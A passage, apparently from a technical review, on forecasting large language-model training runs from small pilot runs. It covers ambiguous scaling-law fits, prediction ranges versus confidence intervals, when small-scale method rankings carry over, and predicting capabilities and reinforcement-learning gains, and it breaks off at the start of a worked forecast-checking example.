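Mlodozeniec and Frei built an artificial example to show that better optimization would not remove the problem. They generated ten pilot runs between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOPs from a curve with two slopes, about 0.47 for small runs and 0.33 for larger ones, and added 2% noise. They chose the curve so that several fits would match it well. Then they fitted a three-coefficient power law with an irreducible loss.

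Two of the fits had fitting losses less than 0.12% apart, and the better one was within 0.02% of the lowest possible. Yet at 300 times the scale of the largest pilot run, one fit's estimate of the compute needed to reach the same loss was 74.6 times the other's. Across all fits with a fitting loss within 1% of the best, the predicted loss for a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOPs ranged from 0.120 to 0.239.

The curve that generated the data gives a loss of about 0.045 at that scale, far below the whole predicted range. The fitted equation has a single slope, so every near-optimal fit reproduced the change of slope with an irreducible loss that did not exist. A prediction range shows how much the fits of one equation disagree, so it can miss the true value entirely if the equation is wrong.

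### How to search all the fits

Mlodozeniec and Frei use a method called branch and bound, which rules out whole regions of coefficients at once and lets them calculate how far a fit is from the best possible. The method requires a quick way to calculate the best fit that a region could contain, which they get by rewriting each penalty. A/N^α becomes P · r^s, where P is the penalty at the smallest model size in the pilot runs, r is e^−α, and s is the logarithm of how many times larger a given model is than that. They rewrite the data penalty in the same way. Raising any of the new coefficients then either raises the predicted losses of the pilot runs or leaves them unchanged.

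The search for the best fit works like this:

1. Set a lowest and a highest value for each coefficient. Together these limits form a box that contains every fit under consideration.
2. Calculate each pilot run's predicted loss with all coefficients at their lowest values, then with all at their highest. Every fit in the box gives a prediction between these two.
3. Find the errors that no fit in the box can avoid. If a run's measured loss is 3.00 and the box allows predictions from 3.10 to 3.40, every fit in it is at least 3.3% off for that run. Applying the Huber formula to these unavoidable errors gives a lower limit on the fitting loss anywhere in the box.
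4. Discard the box if its lower limit is no better than the best fit found so far. Otherwise, cut it in half and repeat the calculation for each half, always working on the box with the lowest limit.
5. Stop when the best fit found is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest limit among the remaining boxes. No undiscovered fit can then be better by more than that tolerance.

A variant of the search finds the range of predictions. It starts with the box that allows the highest predicted loss for the target run, discards boxes that cannot contain a near-optimal fit and splits those that might. It stops when the box with the highest remaining prediction contains only fits that meet a very slightly looser tolerance. A matching search finds the lowest prediction. Every near-optimal fit is guaranteed to predict a loss between these two values, and the range is no wider than the range from all fits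 that meet the looser tolerance.

A third version maps every set of coefficients that fits the data almost as well as the best set, instead of just the forecasts those sets produce. In an example with three coefficients, these sets formed a long, curved region, where changing one coefficient required changing the others to keep a close fit.

These guarantees apply only to one equation, within the limits set in the first step. The method also treats each measured loss as exact, but a different random seed would have given a slightly different loss and so a different set of near-optimal fits.

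The other obstacle is computing time, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of coefficients. In the artificial example, each search for one end of the prediction range took at most 45 seconds. For the additive law, which has five coefficients, Mlodozeniec and Frei could certify the best fit but not the prediction range at the tight tolerances they needed. A developer who uses the additive law can still copy their less compute-intensive approach of searching locally for the highest and lowest forecasts among fits at least as good as the standard one. The result carries no guarantee, but it may reveal that a forecast is ambiguous. SL² uses such rival fits when choosing the next pilot run.

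### Prediction ranges and confidence intervals

A prediction range comes from one set of measured losses and covers every fit within a tolerance that the developer picks. The tolerance doesn't determine how often the range contains the true loss, so a range for fits within 1% of the best is not a 99% confidence interval. If the developer repeated all the pilot runs with new random noise and computed a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of those intervals should contain the value being estimated, provided that the equation and the assumptions about noise are correct.

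With squared errors and normally distributed noise, a 95% confidence interval for a forecast is approximately the range of forecasts from all fits whose total squared error exceeds the minimum by at most a fraction t²/(n − p) of that minimum. Here n is the number of runs, p is the number of coefficients, and t is the multiplier from Student's t-distribution, which is close to 2 when there are many runs. The fraction is about 3% for the 123 Chinchilla runs and five coefficients, and about 80% for ten runs and three coefficients.

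The Huber penalty changes these numbers somewhat, but a fit 180% above the minimum is still much worse than noise could explain on ladders of this size. The 1% tolerance in the artificial example admits far fewer fits than a confidence interval for ten runs would, so the 74.6-fold disagreement understates the statistical uncertainty there.

Confidence intervals can also omit part of the uncertainty. The 90% band that Zhao and Ren draw around an extrapolated curve does so by design, because it treats the irreducible loss as known. Bryant and Liu point out that a bootstrap interval covers uncertainty about the fitted curve but not the scatter of new runs around it, so it is too narrow for predicting a single target run. They suggest setting the width from the errors on runs held out in the direction of the extrapolation, which would be the largest pilot runs for a forecast about a larger model.

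Resampling also cannot show how the estimate would change with a different choice of pilot runs. When Videau and colleagues fitted the additive law repeatedly to different subsets of their full SK-Grid, they estimated the irreducible loss at 1.75 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.02. When they used only the low-compute edges of the same grid, they got 2.16 nats with the same standard deviation, which is far too small to account for the 0.41-nat difference.

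## Predicting which of two methods will be better at scale

A developer choosing between two optimizers, architectures or datasets only needs to know which one will do better in the target run. Errors common to both forecasts cancel out, but the methods may differ by less than the remaining uncertainty, and the one that does better in small runs may do worse in large ones.

### Two curves that cross

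Let c be a run's compute divided by that of the largest pilot run. Suppose method A's loss follows 2 + 1.00c^(−0.10) and method B's follows 2 + 1.03c^(−0.12).

| Compute, c | Loss with A | Loss with B | B minus A | B's excess loss compared with A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.585 | 3.790 | +0.205 | 13% higher |
| 0.1 | 3.259 | 3.358 | +0.099 | 8% higher |
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.030 | +0.030 | 3% higher |
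| 10 | 2.794 | 2.781 | −0.013 | 2% lower |
| 1,000 | 2.501 | 2.450 | −0.052 | 10% lower |

B is worse than A in every pilot run, but it overtakes A at about 4.4 times the compute of the largest pilot. At c = 1, A reaches B's loss with 26% less compute. At c = 1,000, A would need almost three times as much compute as B to match its loss.

A shrinking gap doesn't by itself mean the curves will cross. If B had the same exponent as A and its excess loss were always 3% higher, the gap would still shrink from 0.048 to 0.030 nats over the pilot runs, but B would never catch up. The warning sign is that B's excess loss falls relative to A's, as the last column shows.

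Seed noise can hide this trend if the pilot runs are close in size. With runs only at c = 0.5 and c = 1, the gap narrows from 0.048 to 0.030 nats. If the noise is 0.01 nats per run, as Porian and colleagues found on OpenWebText2, the change in the gap has a standard error of 0.01 × √4 = 0.02 nats, because it depends on four runs. The gap would then appear to widen about one time in five. Making the true change twice its standard error would take six seeds per method at each size, or 24 runs. Moving the smaller runs to c = 0.01 would take less compute and make the change 0.175 nats, almost nine times the standard error at the same noise level.

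The choice between methods also depends on how the developer handles the irreducible loss E. Suppose the developer fits a separate curve to each method's three pilot runs in the table, leaving E free in each fit. Even with noise of only 0.0027 nats, the predicted difference at c = 1,000 has a standard error of about 0.04 nats, and the developer would wrongly choose A roughly one time in ten. If the developer knows that E is 2 for both methods, the standard error falls to about 0.005 nats and the right choice is almost certain. Even a wrong value of E can work if it is the same for both methods. With E set to 1.9, the forecasts are 2.48 for A and 2.42 for B, which are too low but in the right order.

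### Gains that change with scale

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) calls an algorithm scale-dependent if its benefit is small or even negative in small runs and grows with compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by calculating how much more compute an older method needs to reach the same loss as a newer one. It compared Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, using models with 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 nats.

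Most other improvements, by contrast, saved a similar share of compute at every size tested. Gundlach and colleagues also trained Transformers without four later changes, including newer activation functions and ways of representing word order, and these models had almost the same scaling exponent as modern Transformers.

The researchers extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for large training runs in 2023, and estimated that LSTMs would need 352 times as much compute as early Transformers. That estimate is much less certain than the measured growth from 7.9 to 29 times, because it extends far beyond the experiments. They acknowledge that the LSTMs might have scaled better with more thorough tuning.

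Other researchers have observed reversals. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, added film genres to the prompts of a recommendation model built on a language model. This made recommendations worse when they trained on a small part of the data but better when they trained on all of it. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model with 35 million parameters did better after 36 passes over a Wikipedia-derived dataset than after 24. At 80 million parameters, the loss was 0.139 nats lower after 24 passes than after 36.

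### Does Muon's advantage shrink?

The evidence on optimizers, the algorithms that update a model's parameters during training, is harder to interpret. AdamW has long been the standard. Newer optimizers such as Muon and Soap treat the parameters as matrices instead of adjusting each number separately, and their developers have often claimed they train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They tuned each optimizer separately and calculated that AdamW would need at most 1.4 times as much data to match any alternative's loss. Many earlier comparisons had used a poorly tuned baseline, and changing only the learning rate in one popular AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast.

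The advantage of the best optimizers also shrank with model size, from as much as 1.4 times at 130 million parameters to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. The ranking also depended on the amount of data. Muon did best at 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron, another matrix-based optimizer, did better than Muon at higher ratios.

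Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, suspect that poor tuning explains the shrinking advantage. They derived rules for adjusting the learning rate and weight decay as models grow. With these rules, Muon, Soap and another optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly disappeared when these hyperparameters were scaled incorrectly.

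A small tuning error could account for the disagreement. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' re-estimated law, moving from a 1.1-fold to a 1.4-fold data advantage at 1.2 billion parameters changes the loss by only about 0.01 to 0.03 nats, depending on the amount of data. Wen and colleagues extrapolated their settings to that size. For AdamW, they checked the extrapolated settings against a full search, and the settings came within 0.003 nats of the best loss. They do not describe such a check for Muon, so it is unclear whether Muon's advantage really shrinks, and the prediction that it will lose at 7 billion parameters is weak evidence.

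Which method is better also depends on whether the developer compares them with equal data or equal training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons with equal data, but that AdamW did better on language models with equal training time, because Muon's updates are slower to compute. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in image and video generation models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Even a correct forecast of pretraining loss may not be enough to choose between the methods. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reports that AdamW did better after fine-tuning once the models had enough pretraining data.

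### When small-scale rankings carry over

Despite these reversals, simply ranking methods at one small size can work well. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 collections of text, using 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds, all at 100 tokens per parameter. For each of the 300 possible pairs of collections, they used small runs to predict which collection would give the billion-parameter model the higher average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

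Ranking the collections by the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models trained on them correctly predicted which would be better at the target scale for about 80% of pairs. Each of these small runs used about 2% of the target run's compute. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several model sizes, but none led to better decisions for the same compute.

Ranking at a single size can never predict that two curves will cross, so its success suggests that relatively few pairs crossed between the small and large models. However, the measured curves crossed often, and Magnusson and colleagues could not easily tell true crossings from noise. A scaling law can in principle predict a crossing, but extrapolating a separate curve for each collection adds uncertainty, which can outweigh the benefit when few curves truly cross. A better way of fitting the curves might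 still beat the simple ranking.

An accuracy of 80% is also weak evidence of how good the chosen collection is. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) points out that a ranking could put the worst of the 25 collections first and still order 92% of pairs correctly, because only the 24 pairs containing that collection would be wrong. The resulting model would score 7.6 percentage points below the best one. This is a worst case, and sizes that ordered more pairs correctly tended to lead to better choices. But a developer who will train on only one collection should measure how far the model trained on the top-ranked collection scores below the best model.

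The settings used for the small runs matter too. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports more than 20,000 training runs. At standard learning rates, the correlation between small and large models' rankings of datasets was below 0.75, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Much smaller learning rates improved it. Lourie and colleagues advise tuning small models thoroughly, but the settings that give a small model its lowest loss are not necessarily the best ones for comparing datasets.

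### Testing changes to recommendation models

Companies that run recommendation systems face this problem constantly, because engineers propose many small changes to a model that is expensive to retrain. *Predictable Scaling* (Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used at Meta. Engineers make a small copy of the existing model, for example by using less data and smaller internal tables, then train it with and without each change. They use the relative difference in loss as the forecast for the full model. A second version of the method also extrapolates each small model's learning curve to estimate where its loss will settle.

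The method used 79% to 88% less compute than full-scale tests. On one model, the simple version's ranking of 14 changes correlated at 0.76 with the true ranking, and extrapolating the learning curves raised this to 0.80. Six of the changes had full-scale effects larger than the difference between identical runs, and the method ranked those six perfectly. That result is of limited use because a developer doesn't know in advance which changes will have large effects at full scale.

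Wesanekar and colleagues tested seven changes to the second model, which used about 35 times as much computation per prediction. For the model's main click predictions, the simple version's average errors were about twice the noise level. Extrapolating the learning curves brought the errors below the noise level, but the correlation rose only to 0.71. They recommend testing any method of shrinking a model on past changes with known results, and rejecting the method if more than 15% to 20% of those changes switch between helping and hurting.

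Chen and colleagues instead fit a scaling law to several small runs of the changed model. They already know the current model's full-scale loss, so they can calculate the probability that the changed model will beat it:

P(improvement) = P(T < (log L₀ − m)/s)

If the predicted logarithm of the changed model's loss is two standard errors of the prediction below the logarithm of the current model's loss, and the fit has five degrees of freedom (runs minus coefficients), then the probability that the changed model will have the lower loss is about 95% under Student's t-distribution. A company might continue testing a change only if the probability of a worthwhile gain exceeds 90%.

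Chen and colleagues use a power law without an irreducible loss term, which would be risky over a long extrapolation. But their suggested small runs use 10% to 50% of the full model size and data, so the full run needs only four times as much compute as the largest of them. Together, the small runs use about 55% as much compute as the full run.

### Where to put the normalization layers

Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the Transformer that differ in where they place normalization layers. The original version, called post-norm, places them after each main operation has added its result to the network's internal signal. Pre-norm places them before each operation, which makes large models easier to train. Researchers proposed pre-norm for Transformers in 2018, but a 2019 study still favored post-norm for translation with plenty of data, and the question was not settled until 2020.

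Lourie and colleagues compared pre-norm and post-norm in models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. They tried 128 configurations of pre-norm at each size. For post-norm, they tried more than 500 at each of the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. They fitted scaling laws to the two smaller sizes, checked them on the third and then refitted them to all three. Pre-norm had the lower loss across the range they tested.

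Far beyond that range, the predicted winner depended on whether the two versions were assumed to have the same irreducible loss, E. With a separate E for each version, the fitted curves crossed and post-norm eventually won, whereas with a shared E, pre-norm's lead grew with compute. Both fits predicted the losses at 134 million parameters about equally well, so that check couldn't show which assumption was right.

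A good argument for sharing E is that both versions learn from the same text, and the text's unpredictability doesn't depend on the architecture. But a particular architecture might never reach E, however large the model becomes. The argument also doesn't apply when a developer compares datasets and measures each model on the kind of text it was trained on.

Post-norm was also harder to tune, and its scaling law fitted less well, so its predicted win at large scale could be an artifact of uneven tuning. Lourie and colleagues preferred pre-norm overall, which matches established practice. But they knew the accepted answer before they began, so their study is weaker evidence that the same approach would settle an open question.

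### Do separate improvements add up?

Developers usually want to combine several improvements, and the method that works best on its own may not be the best addition to a model that already includes others. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five changes to a language model that used about 51 million parameters per token and was trained on 300 million tokens. Testing every combination would have required 32 configurations. Sengupta trained a balanced set of 16, with two seeds each.

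Averaging over the combinations gives the effect of each change:

| Change | Average change in loss, in nats |
|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, which uses only some of the parameters for each token | −0.098 |
| Muon instead of AdamW | −0.051 |
| Replacing six of the eight attention layers with a recurrent layer | −0.037 |
| Extra normalization | −0.019 |
| A gate on the attention output | +0.002 |

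Seed noise was 0.0036 nats per run, and the first four effects were far larger than their estimated uncertainty. The mixture-of-experts models had about three times as many total parameters, which may explain part of their advantage.

Testing changes one at a time can be misleading. Adding the gate to the original model lowered the loss by 0.019 nats in one seed, about as much as extra normalization did on average, but the gate had almost no effect across the tested combinations. A developer who tested each change only against the original model might have adopted a gate that added nothing to the final design.

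The large gains mostly added up, but some pairs of changes interacted. For example, Muon reduced the loss by about 0.063 nats in models with ordinary attention but by 0.038 in models with the recurrent layers. These estimates assume that interactions among three or more changes are negligible, which can't be checked from the 16 combinations tested. Sengupta also tested only one model size, so a developer would have to repeat the experiment at another size to learn whether the interactions grow.

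Multiplying the compute savings from individual changes can overestimate the savings from combining them. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the individual savings from the switch to Transformers and later improvements, and got a factor of 21.7. When they combined the changes in one model, they measured a factor of only 7.9.

### When to trust a small-scale ranking

The crossing example gives a way to judge how long a lead will last. Suppose the trailing method's excess loss is r times the leader's in the largest pilot run and its exponent is larger by Δ. The curves cross at

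c = r^(1/Δ)

A method with a 3% lead in excess loss stays ahead up to 1,000 times the largest pilot run's compute only if Δ is below about 0.004. For a 10% lead, the limit is about 0.014. With the three pilot sizes in the first table, noise of 0.0027 nats and a known E, the standard error of Δ is about 0.001, so a developer could detect a Δ large enough to reverse the ranking. The estimate of Δ becomes much less reliable if each method needs its own E.

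Most of the encouraging evidence covers short extrapolations. Wesanekar and colleagues' full runs used about 5 to 8 times as much compute as their small ones, and Magnusson and colleagues' billion-parameter runs used roughly 50 times as much as their 150-million-parameter runs. Neither result shows that a ranking will hold when compute increases by a factor of 1,000.

A ranking is most trustworthy when the difference between the methods is well above the noise, the better method's relative advantage holds steady or grows as size increases, and the developer has tuned both methods separately at each size. The comparison should also match the target run in tokens per parameter, in the other improvements included, and in whether the limit is data, compute or time. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that rankings are more likely to change when scores are similar or the evaluation is noisy.

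If the methods are close, the developer can keep both and compare them again at an intermediate size. In the crossing example, training both at c = 10 would take 2% of the compute of a target run at c = 1,000. B would lead by 0.013 nats, which is more than three times the standard error of the difference if the noise is 0.0027 nats per run.

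## Predicting capabilities rather than loss

A developer who has chosen a method and forecast its loss still doesn't know what the model will be able to do. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and only a little of that text bears on any one skill. Many tasks also need a long series of correct steps. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes a 20-step solution 12% of the time. This rises to 36% at 95% per step, and to 67% at 98%. Gradual improvement in predicting text can therefore produce a sudden rise in accuracy, the share of test questions a model answers correctly.

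### Two routes from compute to accuracy

A developer can forecast accuracy in two stages, by predicting the target run's loss and then converting it to accuracy with a second curve fitted to completed models. The developer can also skip loss and fit accuracy directly to compute.

In the two-stage route, the second curve can magnify the error from the first. The two near-optimal fits in the earlier example, for instance, predict slightly different losses at 10²³ FLOPs. Suppose accuracy depends on the loss L as follows:

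accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(k(L − 2)))

The model scores 50% at a loss of 2, and k sets how steeply accuracy rises as loss falls.

| Fit | Predicted loss | Accuracy on a gradual task (k = 4) | Accuracy on a steep task (k = 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.032 | 47% | 22% |
| Second | 1.986 | 51% | 64% |

On the steep task, a 2% disagreement about loss becomes a 42-point disagreement about accuracy. Errors in the second curve add to this. If the developer puts the midpoint at a loss of 2.02 instead of 2, the higher forecast rises from 64% to 80%. The pilot runs can't help locate the midpoint, because they would all score zero at 10²⁰ FLOPs and below.

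The direct route avoids the error in the loss forecast, but it needs pilot models that get some answers right. Suppose the first fit is correct and the developer adds runs at 10²² and 3 × 10²² FLOPs. On a steep task with 1,000 questions, the two models should get about 4 and 34 right. The developer draws a logistic curve in log compute through the two scores. If the smaller model happens to get 2 right, the curve predicts 45% at 10²³ FLOPs, but if it gets 6 right, the prediction is 20%.

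### How many tasks scale predictably

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how regularly task performance follows loss on 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues' study. It counted a task as predictable if the results lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) qualified. On the others, performance got worse as loss fell, changed direction, was very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

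The trend also depended on the text used to measure loss. One comparison used models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, two collections of mostly web text. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models looked better when it was measured on computer code. The models and their answers were the same in both cases.

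The trends also depended on details of the test. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared Gadre and colleagues' results on ten tasks with those from Magnusson and colleagues' DataDecide models. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' results but improved smoothly in the DataDecide models. The two studies used different architectures and prompts, and a different number of answer choices for this task. The DataDecide models showed no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but only because their losses covered too narrow a range.

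The 39% is the share of tasks that closely fit one kind of curve, not the share of forecasts that came true. Performance that stays flat and then rises may follow an S-shaped curve, which a developer could extrapolate if some pilot runs had reached the rise. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) used a more flexible method, training a neural network to predict future accuracy from a model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic scaling laws.

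### Fitting accuracy directly

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. For models trained at a fixed number of tokens per parameter, they fitted

−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy as a fraction. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. Under this law, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q by the same fraction. A model family that scores 20% at 10²¹ FLOPs and 40% at 10²² should therefore score 59% at 10²³.

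They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. To test the law, they fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The table compares the law's average errors, in percentage points, with those of a broken power law on some of the 12 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Direct law | Broken power law |
|---|---|---|
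| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| Average of all 12 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The broken law was more accurate on six of the 12 benchmarks, so the averages are weak evidence for the simpler equation. The direct law had a clearer advantage over the two-stage method. In a separate comparison, its predictions were off by 1.5 points on average, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-stage method. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors compounding between the stages.

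These results are compatible with the 39% figure because the studies addressed different questions under different conditions. Krajewski and colleagues tested 12 popular benchmarks, while the 46 tasks include parts of BIG-Bench, a varied collection. They warn that performance on BIG-Bench may rise in steps. They also used one training recipe and extrapolated less than sevenfold. When fitting the law, they left out runs that scored within 5 points of random guessing, which removes the flat stretch that makes sudden improvements hard to forecast.

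Their law also applies only to the data mixture it was fitted on. When they trained models on C4 alone, scores on mathematics and code stayed at chance. The direct route therefore suits a developer who has settled on a training recipe and whose pilot models can already do some of the task. It is much less useful for forecasting an ability that small models lack, for example when a developer wants to know whether a model will cross a safety threshold.

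### Tasks that small models cannot do

One way around this problem is to make the test easier by controlled amounts. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave models part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model that had seen the solution influence each token. They found that extra help raised accuracy in much the same way as extra compute, so they fitted both with one S-shaped curve:

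accuracy = low + (high − low) · σ(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃)

Here H is the amount of help and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The full equation also includes a minimum score. The developer measures small models at many levels of help, fits the curve, and then sets H to zero to predict how a large model will do unaided.

In the Delphi series, a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs scored 25.9% on GSM8K, while every model trained with less than 10²² FLOPs scored 2% or less. An ordinary accuracy curve fitted to runs of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding runs of up to 10²² FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points. The hinted law came within 3 points when extrapolated a thousandfold from the runs of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs. Across several model families and benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

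The method still needs good measurements. The average error across different sets of pilot runs was 3.3 points with several seeds at most Delphi sizes, but 10.2 points with only the original seeds. The test was not fully blind, because van Adrichem and colleagues chose the equation after studying complete model families. The developer also needs correct worked solutions, which may not exist for the hardest tasks.

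### When equal loss means equal ability

Loss is a better guide to capabilities when the training data stay the same. Lourie and colleagues rely on this link between loss and capabilities in *Small-Scale Experiments* when they compare architectures by pretraining loss. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested the link with more than 6,000 checkpoints and found that changing the architecture or optimizer settings had little effect on it.

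However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured performance by the loss on correct answers rather than by accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, this loss followed a smooth curve for a model called Mamba, even though the model's accuracy never rose above chance.

Changing the training data substantially shifted the relationship between loss and capabilities, because models with the same average loss can have different strengths. Suppose the validation text is 90% general prose and 10% mathematics. One model has a loss of 2.00 on both. Another, trained on more mathematics, has a loss of 2.05 on prose and 1.55 on mathematics. Both models average 2.00, but the second is likely to solve more mathematical problems.

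Loss on general text is a poor way to compare models from different developers. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used it to rank 18 reasoning models, and the ranking had an average correlation of only 0.36 with the models' performance on six hard benchmarks. They also ran expert solutions through each model and measured, for example, how often its first choice for the next token matched the expert's. A combination of such measures, tuned on other benchmarks, raised the correlation to 0.81. Within single training runs, measures of this kind roughly halved the error in forecasts of a model's accuracy at up to 18 times the compute.

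Another approach uses scores on standard benchmarks in place of loss. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that three underlying measures explained about 97% of the variation in benchmark scores among 77 public models. It also accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, using such measures from models weaker than GPT-3.5. But forecasting a future model also requires knowing how quickly these measures improve with compute, and for the most general one this rate varied more than fourfold between model families.

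Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability, even when the data are the same. *Nexus* (2026) describes an optimizer that outperformed AdamW on other tasks at the same pretraining loss, although Muon showed no such advantage. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay raised a billion-parameter model's pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.706 but made the model noticeably better after fine-tuning. That increase is almost four times the predicted loss gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, so choosing the model with the lower loss would have been a clear mistake.

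### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning needs a forecast of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, modeled the share of problems solved, R, as

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. C includes only the compute used for reinforcement learning. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the results up to 100,000. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

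Training methods differed in both speed and performance ceiling, so the best method at a small budget might not be the best at a larger one. For example, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%.

Short runs provide little information about the ceiling on a model's score. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and scores 33%, 40% and 47% at a quarter, half and all of the largest pilot budget. A curve with no ceiling that gains 6.7 points with every doubling of compute matches all three scores exactly.

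| Compute, relative to the largest pilot run | Curve with a ceiling | Constant gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 62% |
| 50 | 60% | 84% |

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this ambiguity. The researchers fitted curves with and without a ceiling to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute. Both kinds of curve fitted the early results almost perfectly. After step 200, the run trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while the run trained on mathematics and code leveled off.

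Forecasts were fairly reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. The effects of training on other skills depended on the starting model. After Qwen and Gemma models were trained on the same mathematics problems, their scores moved in opposite directions on many tasks outside mathematics. The results also depended on how many attempts Cheng and colleagues allowed. In mathematics, training often raised accuracy on the first attempt but lowered the share of problems the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts.

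Pretraining loss can still help with these forecasts. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small models on chess games, then used reinforcement learning to teach them to solve puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and the rank correlation reached 0.99 at the largest budget. Models pretrained on more data also improved faster. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. But the estimated rates of improvement became misleading on easy puzzles, where strong models were already close to the maximum score.

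The choice of metric also affects how far a developer can forecast. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing agents and found that average game scores did not extrapolate well. They instead compared every pair of agents on the same game levels and calculated Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. These ratings rose steadily with compute and allowed accurate forecasts at up to 100 times the compute of the runs used to make them.

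In one game, Craftax, each tenfold increase in compute added about 224 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with that advantage would beat the weaker one on about 78% of levels. The rating is easier to predict than the game score, but a developer can't use it to work out which parts of the game the stronger agent can complete.

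## Checking a forecast before the compute is spent

The person who approves a large run usually sees the forecast as one number and a graph whose curve passes close to every pilot run. Neither shows how wrong the number could be. A reviewer can find out much more with a small fraction of the large run's compute, and the checks are the same whether a person or an AI agent made the forecast.

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to spend 10²³ FLOPs on a target run. It already has a model with a loss of 2.04, so the new one is worth training only if its loss will be lower. The developer has trained seven pilot runs, each with its compute divided optimally, and knows from repeated runs that seed noise is about 0.003 nats.

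| Pilot compute (FLOPs) | Loss |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 4.399 |
| 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | 3.918 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.515 |
| 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3.199 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.934 |
| 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.721 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.552 |

The forecaster fits a power law with a constant and gets

L = 1.80 + 0.75 · (C/10²⁰)^(−0.18)

This gives 2.016 for the target run, comfortably below 2.04. The pilots together took about 0.15% of the target's compute.

### Why a high R² is no check

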